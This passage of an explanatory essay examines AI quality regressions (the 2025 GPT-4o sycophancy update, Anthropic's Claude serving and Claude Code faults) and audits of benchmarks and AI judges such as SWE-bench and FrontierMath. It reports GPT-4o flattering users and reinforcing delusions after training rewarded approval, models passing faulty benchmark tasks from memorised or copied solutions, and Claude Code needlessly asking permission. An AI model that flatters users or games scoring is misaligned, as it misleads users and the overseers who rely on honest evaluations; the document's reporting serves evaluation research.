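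Audits by people cost much more. Suppose an independent audit costs $15,000 and the provider changes its model three times a year. A recruitment agency with 12 employees would have to pay $45,000 a year, which might be more than it saves by using the tool. It could instead pay for one independent audit a year and have the auditor provide a set of test applications, with limits for each result. After each change, an employee could run the test in a day and call the auditor back only if a result crosses a limit. But the employee may not want to find a problem, so the auditor should also see the results that passed.

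The agency could avoid unannounced changes by running a model with public weights on its own computers. It would then need the hardware and someone to maintain it, and any update to its serving software could also cause version drift.

Most small employers buy a finished hiring tool, and the tool's maker can more easily test each new model. If the maker has 500 customers, a $15,000 audit costs $30 per customer. But the maker can't test everything for them, because one employer may interview the top 5% of applicants and another the top 40%, and a model that treats two groups alike at one cut-off may not do so at the other.

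## GPT-4o and Claude: faults that users noticed before the developers' tests did

On three occasions between April 2025 and April 2026, an updated OpenAI or Anthropic product passed its developer's tests but got worse in use, and the developer examined it again only after users complained. The maker of a hiring tool can also test each new model before its customers depend on it, but with far fewer staff and much less data.

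The faults in GPT-4o and Claude were regressions, the engineering term for a loss of quality caused by a change to a system that worked before. OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In 2025 Anthropic changed the systems that run its Claude models, and in 2026 it changed Claude Code, the program around them.

Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the two companies' own reports. The companies admit to embarrassing mistakes, which makes the reports easier to believe. But both had customers to reassure, and none of the reports includes an outside check of the figures.

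### GPT-4o and the reward for pleasing users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

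OpenAI explained the cause a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

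Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but in an early assessment it said it believed the update had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

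Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, called offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. But the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used in training, so a model that had learned in training to win approval would also do well in the A/B tests.

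None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage it. Expert testers, who talk to each new model, came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' vague doubt against good test results and approving users. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The doubt was hard to act on because nobody had said what a fix would look like. But the update was routine and could have waited a few days, long enough for somebody to write a hundred prompts describing bad ideas and count how often each version of the model praised the ideas.

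By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The most important change afterwards was to the release rules. OpenAI's safety tests could already block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. It now promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial stage for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced the April update because it expected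 few people to notice.

### Three faults in the systems that run Claude

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced Claude's faults in August 2025 to the systems that run the models, which had not changed themselves. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and a change that works on one kind can fail on another.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 began wrongly going to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

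About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none.

A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers with Google chips. The software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

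The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. After Claude calculates the probabilities for the next token, the software discards the unlikely candidates and picks at random from the rest. Suppose Claude gives "Paris" a 95% chance and "Lyon" 3%. If the software wrongly discards "Paris", the user gets a less likely token, even though Claude calculated the probabilities correctly.

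Anthropic had seen a similar fault in December 2024, when its software for Google's chips occasionally dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. It also removed the change from Opus 3, where users' reports fitted the bug, and from Sonnet 4, where it couldn't reproduce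 the problem.

From late August the three faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, spot checks and releasing a change to a small group first, didn't reveal the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a stray character into a program, for example, it may see the error message, correct the line and pass the test, while a user watching it loses time and patience. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and it had not been running its quality tests continuously on the live systems, where the misrouting happened.

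Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those nobody has reported, so engineers investigating complaints that Claude had got worse often couldn't see the exchanges that would have helped them reproduce the fault. Dropping these limits would expose much private material to find a few bugs. A feedback button is a better compromise because users choose which conversations to share.

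Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. On 9 September it announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had fixed the misrouting. But according to the postmortem, Anthropic didn't finish rolling out the fix on its own platform until 16 September, so a customer who relied on the log could have stopped checking for the fault a week too early.

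### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic said in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, that the changes did not affect the models or the API, the connection through which other companies use them. An employer that tested Claude through the API would therefore not have found the faults.

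On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting affects how long the model works through a problem before it answers. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. It announced the change in a dialog box, and most users kept the new default.

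Anthropic says it restored the old setting on 7 April. VentureBeat's description of that day's release notes lists business customers and people who pay by usage, but not individual subscribers, so some subscribers may have waited longer.

The second change, on 26 March, affected the record of Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this record so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. It also keeps a cache, a temporary store that saves the servers from processing the same text again. The cache expires after a long break, which makes resuming the session slow and expensive. Anthropic's engineers decided that when a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code would discard the old reasoning once.

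A coding error made Claude Code discard Claude's earlier reasoning again on every later turn. Claude might decide to leave a file alone because another program depended on it, lose that reasoning, and then edit the file a few steps later. Users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the error also caused reports that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly, because the servers had to keep processing text that the cache no longer held. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

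On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten the model's output. Claude was to write at most 25 words between tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. Final answers were to stay within 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression.

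During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and used a wider set of tests to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic hasn't said how many trials it ran. When engineers run many tests, one may show a drop by chance, though the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists dozens of changes for 16 April but not this instruction, so customers who read it couldn't connect the instruction with a change in quality.

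Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, but many were using internal test versions instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also helped to hide the caching fault. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test had also missed the fault, which appeared only after an hour's break. Finding the cause took more than a week.

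Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was faulty, and the test doesn't show how many false warnings the reviewer would raise about sound code.

### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint came on 2 April, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. In her analysis, the average number of times Claude read before each edit fell from 6.6 to two, according to Claw Times. TechRadar reports that cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

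Laurenzo also estimated that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, disputed this on Hacker News. Since February, Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning by default and left it out of the saved files, so an analysis of those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Cherny agreed that two other changes could have affected how long Claude thought: a February switch that let the model decide for itself, and the lower default effort in March.

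His objection weakens the estimate of reasoning depth, but not the counts of files read and edits made, because the session files record those actions directly. Those counts could still have changed for other reasons. They came from one company's programmers, whose work may have become harder or different.

The dates also limit what the analysis can confirm. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim, but finds that the symptoms closely match the three causes. They can match at most two, because Anthropic added the brevity instruction two weeks after Laurenzo published. The decline she reported in February also came before the first of the three changes. It may have resulted from letting the model decide how long to think, which the postmortem doesn't count as a fault.

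### Why a small regression can pass a test

Developers can miss a small regression even with a well-designed test. Suppose the old version of a coding agent completes 80% of tasks and the new one completes 77%. An engineer wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (5% significance) and detects this drop 80% of the time (80% power). If all the trials are independent, the number needed for each version is:

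n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,900

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle part adds up how much a single trial varies in each version. The last part squares the gap between the versions, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many trials. If each trial is a coding task that costs $2 to run, comparing the two versions costs almost $12,000.

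A team that ran only 200 trials per version would detect the 3-point drop about one time in nine. About one time in four, the worse version would do at least as well as the better one.

A team can often run fewer trials if it gives both versions the same tasks and compares the results task by task. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that counts only the tasks on which the versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 tasks, with the old version succeeding on 65 of these and the new one on 35. If the versions were equally good, the old one would succeed on at least 65 of the 100 only about 0.2% of the time. An engineer who compared only the overall scores of 80% and 77%, as though they came from separate sets of tasks, would put the chance of such a drop at about 5%.

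At that rate of disagreement, the engineer needs about 870 tasks instead of 2,900. Kübler and colleagues used the method to detect an accuracy drop as small as 0.3%. But the method needs far fewer tasks only when the two versions usually agree, and even the same version of a coding agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. If the versions disagree on 30% of tasks, the engineer needs about 2,600, only slightly fewer than the original 2,900.

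Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to find. In early August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Even if all of them had failed, an 80% success rate would have dropped only to about 79.4%, and detecting a drop that small takes more than 60,000 independent trials per version. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, about 180 trials per version would have been enough on the same assumption, provided the tests went through the same faulty routing as users' requests.

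Outsiders face the same problem with smaller budgets. The independent tracker Marginlab runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker counts a change in a day's result as real only if it is at least about 13.8 percentage points. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400. The brevity instruction lasted four days, or 200 tasks. The threshold for that many tasks would be about 7 points, so the tracker would probably have missed a 3-point drop.

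### Complaints as an early but noisy trigger

Users run far more trials than any test team, on tasks that nobody at the company thought to test. They noticed the GPT-4o problem within days, because the update changed ChatGPT's manner for everyone at once. Faults that were milder or affected fewer people took longer to find and repair.

| Change | Began | Developer's repair | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
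| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | 3–4 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September | 30–42 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August to 2 September, depending on the model | 3–8 days |
| Error in token selection | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–17 days |
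| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Repeated loss of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

In both Claude cases, Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Suppose a product has a million users a day and 1,000 of them complain even when it works well. If a fault affects 0.8% of users and one in a hundred of those complains, the company gets 80 extra complaints, which it could easily put down to a busy day or a popular post. If the fault spreads to 16% of users, it adds 1,600 complaints and is hard to miss.

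A rise in complaints doesn't reveal the cause. When negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to a routine load-balancing change it had made that day. In 2026, many users suspected that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude to save computing power. The company denied this, but the suspicion was understandable because it had recently tightened usage limits at busy times in response to rising demand. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, when a model seems to have got worse, the fault is often in the surrounding software.

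Some evidence behind the complaints was wrong. On 12 April 2026, BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen 15 points on the company's hallucination test and dropped from second place to tenth. As VentureBeat reported, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier result covered six tasks and the later one covered 30. On the six tasks included in both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single answer.

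People can also become harder to please. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory that users get used to a model that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws. They may also give it harder work. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, but the one he was writing about was justified, because a faulty upgrade had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

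*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated weeks of complaints about Codex, its coding agent, and found several small faults but no single large one. The faults included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also moved to more complicated setups, which can make Codex less accurate.

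In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch describes a fault that OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025, a month before it published the findings of its investigation. The developer reported the fault in January 2026, with a way to reproduce it and measurements of its effect, and OpenAI fixed it that month. Vague complaints had prompted the investigation, but this fault came to light through a report that engineers could test.

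GPT-4o users' ratings favoured the update in the trial, but users complained about it publicly after its release. Users usually rate one answer at a time, and a flattering answer can be pleasant to read. The harm becomes clearer over many conversations, or when other people see what the model has encouraged. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Counting complaints wouldn't have fully solved this, because someone whose delusion ChatGPT supports may be satisfied with its answers.

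How a company answers complaints affects whether users keep sending them. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early responses and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. A software consultant pointed out to LeadDev that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change. However, Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had enabled it to find and fix the faults.

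### Promised remedies and the evidence for them

OpenAI's main remedy after the GPT-4o update was to make it easier for testers' doubts to stop a release. In 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on its live systems and better tools for investigating feedback. In 2026 it promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of tests after every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

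OpenAI published both statements within days of the rollback, too early to include results. Outsiders can't tell whether the new rule it promised changes decisions unless they see a later update that OpenAI held back over a tester's concern despite good ratings.

Anthropic's 2025 promises have a mixed record. In 2026 the company said it could immediately rule out a fault in the systems that run Claude. That is consistent with better testing of those systems, though Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason. But its tests again missed problems that users had noticed, this time in the program around the model. The 2025 remedies were too narrow to prevent these problems, because a test of the live servers wouldn't show that Claude Code was deleting its record of earlier reasoning.

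The 2026 promises would also help with some faults more than others. Having staff use the public version is sensible, and OpenAI's Codex team had done the same six months earlier. But this practice might not have exposed the caching fault, because the display change hid that fault in the public version too.

Testing every edit to the system prompt is a more direct way to catch faults like the brevity instruction, but it takes a lot of work. Removing each line of a 50-line prompt in turn and running 870 tasks each time takes 43,500 runs per model. At 5% significance, two or three harmless lines would also appear to matter by chance. InfoQ reports one user's unconfirmed claim that the brevity wording stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. Anthropic could settle such disputes by publishing each version of the prompt.

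There are signs that developers now admit faults sooner. Editor J writes in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that OpenAI's Codex lead acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and announced the next day that both were fixed. Anthropic took a month to fix the misrouting, but the Codex bugs may just have been easier to see. Better evidence would be how many regressions each company caught before release and how many were first found by users, but none of these reports gives those numbers.

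Gradual release can make complaints much more useful if the company records which version each complaint is about. In the earlier example of a product with a million users, suppose the developer gives a faulty update to 10,000 of them. Total complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,100, which may not attract attention, but complaints among those 10,000 users rise from 10 to 110. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. The Codex team built a way to do this that autumn, and could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it.

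## Benchmarks and AI judges: re-examining the tools that score other models

When Anthropic's engineers removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time, they used tests to find which lines did harm. AI laboratories make many decisions this way. They run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and marking rules, and use software to mark the answers. For code, the software is usually a test program that runs the model's work and checks the result. For essays, advice or long mathematical arguments, it is often an AI judge, a second model that grades the answer.

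Laboratories use scores from benchmarks and AI judges to choose which version of a model to release and to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. Some scorers also supply rewards in training, as user ratings did for GPT-4o, so the model can learn the scorer's faults.

Suppose a laboratory compares two coding models. Model A writes correct fixes for 90% of tasks and model B for 85%. The tests reject 10% of A's correct fixes but only 2% of B's, because A tends to name things differently from the original programmers. A scores 81% and B scores 83.3%, so the laboratory picks the worse model. More trials would reduce random error but not this bias, so they would make the laboratory more confident in the wrong choice.

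### How 93 developers checked SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before that fix, and has to write its own. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and the rest of the code still works.

Those tests came with the original fix, so some of them check details that only its programmer could have known. In one task, a library ignored a setting called "copy". The programmers decided to warn users that the setting did nothing. The test requires their warning word for word, but the report given to the model doesn't mention a warning.

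OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the benchmark's creators tried to remove tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. They recruited 93 software developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks for both problems, from 0 to 3. Removing every task that received a 2 or 3 from any of them eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the old one.

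The rule was strict. If each of the three developers spots a given fault 70% of the time, and they miss things independently, all three will miss it in only 2.7% of cases (0.3³). But three people who read the same report and the same test may well overlook the same detail.

OpenAI named the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and it became a standard measure in announcements of new models. OpenAI also used it in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging when a model's abilities become dangerous.

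A year later, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the whole set. But they based their confidence mainly on the 2024 review, so their estimate was only partly a new check.

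### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found.

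| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that require one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One faulty task involves a tool that draws diagrams of code. The model must make the tool take account of type hints, a kind of note in the code. The original programmer did this with a new function named "get_annotation". The hidden tests begin by loading a function with that name, so if a model's solution does the same job under another name, the tests crash before they check anything. In another task, the description covers only one of the three problems that the original fix solved, but the tests cover all three.

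The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the set. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. The way it chose tasks also made it likely to find tests that are too strict and miss tests that are too lenient, since a lenient test lets a wrong solution pass without a visible failure.

These faults matter most near the top of the scale. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model scoring 80.9% would have only about 14 valid tasks left to solve, and small differences between leading models would be weak evidence of which one writes better code.

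Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training. In one case, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which only 418 are valid, and two models each solve 400, scoring 80%. If the first solved only valid tasks, it got 96% of them right, while if the second solved 31 faulty tasks from memory, it got only 88% of the valid ones right.

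To look for more signs of memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For certain tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so from a task's identifying number alone. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked questions, another AI judge checked that it hadn't given too much away. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks showed these signs, so it's hard to tell how much memorisation raises scores.

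Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, disputes that public data make such benchmarks invalid. He argues that models don't memorise the answers, because they scored about 0% at first. This is a fair point about early models, which took the test when the fixes were already public. But a more capable model may make better use of what it has seen, and a model that hadn't seen a fix would struggle to reproduce it word for word. In June 2026, SWE-bench's own page still presented the 500 tasks as a reliable set and didn't mention the audit. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although the description in its *SWE-bench Verified* repeats the old estimate of 5% to 10%.

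The 2024 reviewers were probably not careless, because the best system at that time solved 20% of the original benchmark and a failure revealed almost nothing about the task. By 2026, strong models so rarely failed the same task repeatedly that reviewers could use these failures to choose which tasks to check.

### The replacement fails the same examination

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, built by the data company Scale AI. Scale AI had drawn its 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including private code from startups. For the 731 public tasks, it chose projects whose licences might deter AI developers from training on their code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says that CAIS also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark to get a clearer signal.

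When OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, it had checked the benchmark for contamination and found less of it, but had not yet published a similar audit of the tests. The next day, an outside reviewer who had looked at 100 random tasks publicly urged developers not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the intended feature, and one required a wrong answer.

OpenAI's own audit followed in July 2026, after the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes three stages. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then ran the tests for these tasks and studied the models' failed attempts. Finally, a researcher decided which tasks were broken, and counted 200 (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI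 estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one very small fault, in which a task's instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two.

The best score is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. The agents counted lenient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and a model can pass those with an incomplete fix. They found that another 23.3% had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were vague or misleading. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above 76.7%, yet the best one scored 80.3%. That model therefore passed at least 26 tasks that should have been very hard to pass honestly. Some models may have guessed well from the surrounding code. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a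 firm that ranks AI models, had found some models copying the solution from a project's stored history.

OpenAI isn't a neutral examiner, because the benchmark scores its models too. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index in mid-June, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. That version of Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro alone, so OpenAI stood to gain if people stopped using the test. But Artificial Analysis had acted weeks before the audit and for its own reasons, and OpenAI had to admit that its recommendation in February was a mistake. Scale AI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. A full re-examination by someone with no model on the leaderboard would settle more than a reply from either OpenAI or Scale AI.

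This time OpenAI did not recommend another benchmark. It called for new ones that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### Wrong answer keys in FrontierMath

Epoch AI repaired its own faulty benchmark, FrontierMath, which has several hundred very hard mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if that answer matches the recorded one and none otherwise. If the problem's author mistakenly recorded 5,040 when the true answer is 5,041, every model that solves the problem gets zero for it.

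Early human reviews had found errors in about one in 20 FrontierMath problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Epoch AI later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final count in June was 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350.

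Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, drawing on Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. This suggests that many of the errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, for all the models alike. Digital Applied found one of the few direct comparisons, in which GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest problems, rose from about 35% to 72.5%.

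The corrections alone probably don't explain GPT-5.5's rise from 35% to 72.5%. Epoch scores models on the problems it keeps private. The old version of the tier had 48 of these, so 35% is 17 right answers. The new version has 41, so 72.5% is about 30. Epoch corrected 12 problems in this tier. Even if GPT-5.5 had originally answered all 12 correctly and been marked wrong, correcting them would have raised its total to only 29. Different settings, or luck in one of the runs, may account for part of the rise.

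FrontierMath also has a link to a company whose models it scores, OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details.

If AI reviewers find errors by disagreeing with the answer key, they will miss any question where the key is wrong and they make the same mistake. Those errors raise scores, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain about them.

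### How far AI judges agree with people

Laboratories can't grade a letter of complaint or a summary of a court case with an answer key, so they often use an AI judge. Before trusting one, a laboratory can compare its verdicts with those of people. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when they gave it pairs of similar answers and swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also found that judges could favour longer answers, and saw signs that some favoured their own. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but a laboratory can still test a new judge for each of these biases.

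An AI judge can agree with people often without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If people consider 80% of a chatbot's answers acceptable, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with them 80% of the time.

More recently, experts examined cases in which Omni-Judge, a model built to mark answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems, disagreed with a newer judge, GPT-5 mini. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. That figure covers only the disagreements, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. If the two judges disagreed on 50 answers out of 1,000, Omni-Judge would have been wrong on about 48 of those 50, and the comparison wouldn't identify any answers on which both judges were wrong.

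A laboratory that knows how often its judge errs can allow for it:

reported score = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of answers that are really right, a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a is 95% and b is 20%. A model that is right 60% of the time gets a score of 65%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 87.5%, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 22.5. The laboratory can measure a and b on a few hundred answers that people have marked, and then work backwards:

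p = (reported score − b) ÷ (a − b)

The correction fails when the models change. A stronger model may make mistakes that are harder to spot, so that the same judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers. If that model is right 80% of the time, the judge will score it at 84%, and a laboratory that still uses the old rate of 20% will estimate its accuracy at 85%. The judge's validation is out of date even though the judge hasn't changed, just as the insurer's fraud model needed a new test after the language model in front of it changed.

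Auditors have begun to use AI judges too. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures in the assistant's replies, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change, so an error by the agent that flags failures could end up in the audit report under a person's name.

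Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners who might have to act on such reports. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also saw the auditing agents as systems that somebody has to maintain and evaluate. Four people can't represent a profession, but their request makes sense given that so few auditors overruled the agents.

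### Who checks the checker

Evaluating an auditing agent requires another scorer, which can have its own faults. People had already checked SWE-bench Verified several times. Programmers wrote the tests, 93 developers reviewed them, and Epoch's researchers examined a sample, yet OpenAI's engineers still found 82 faulty tasks.

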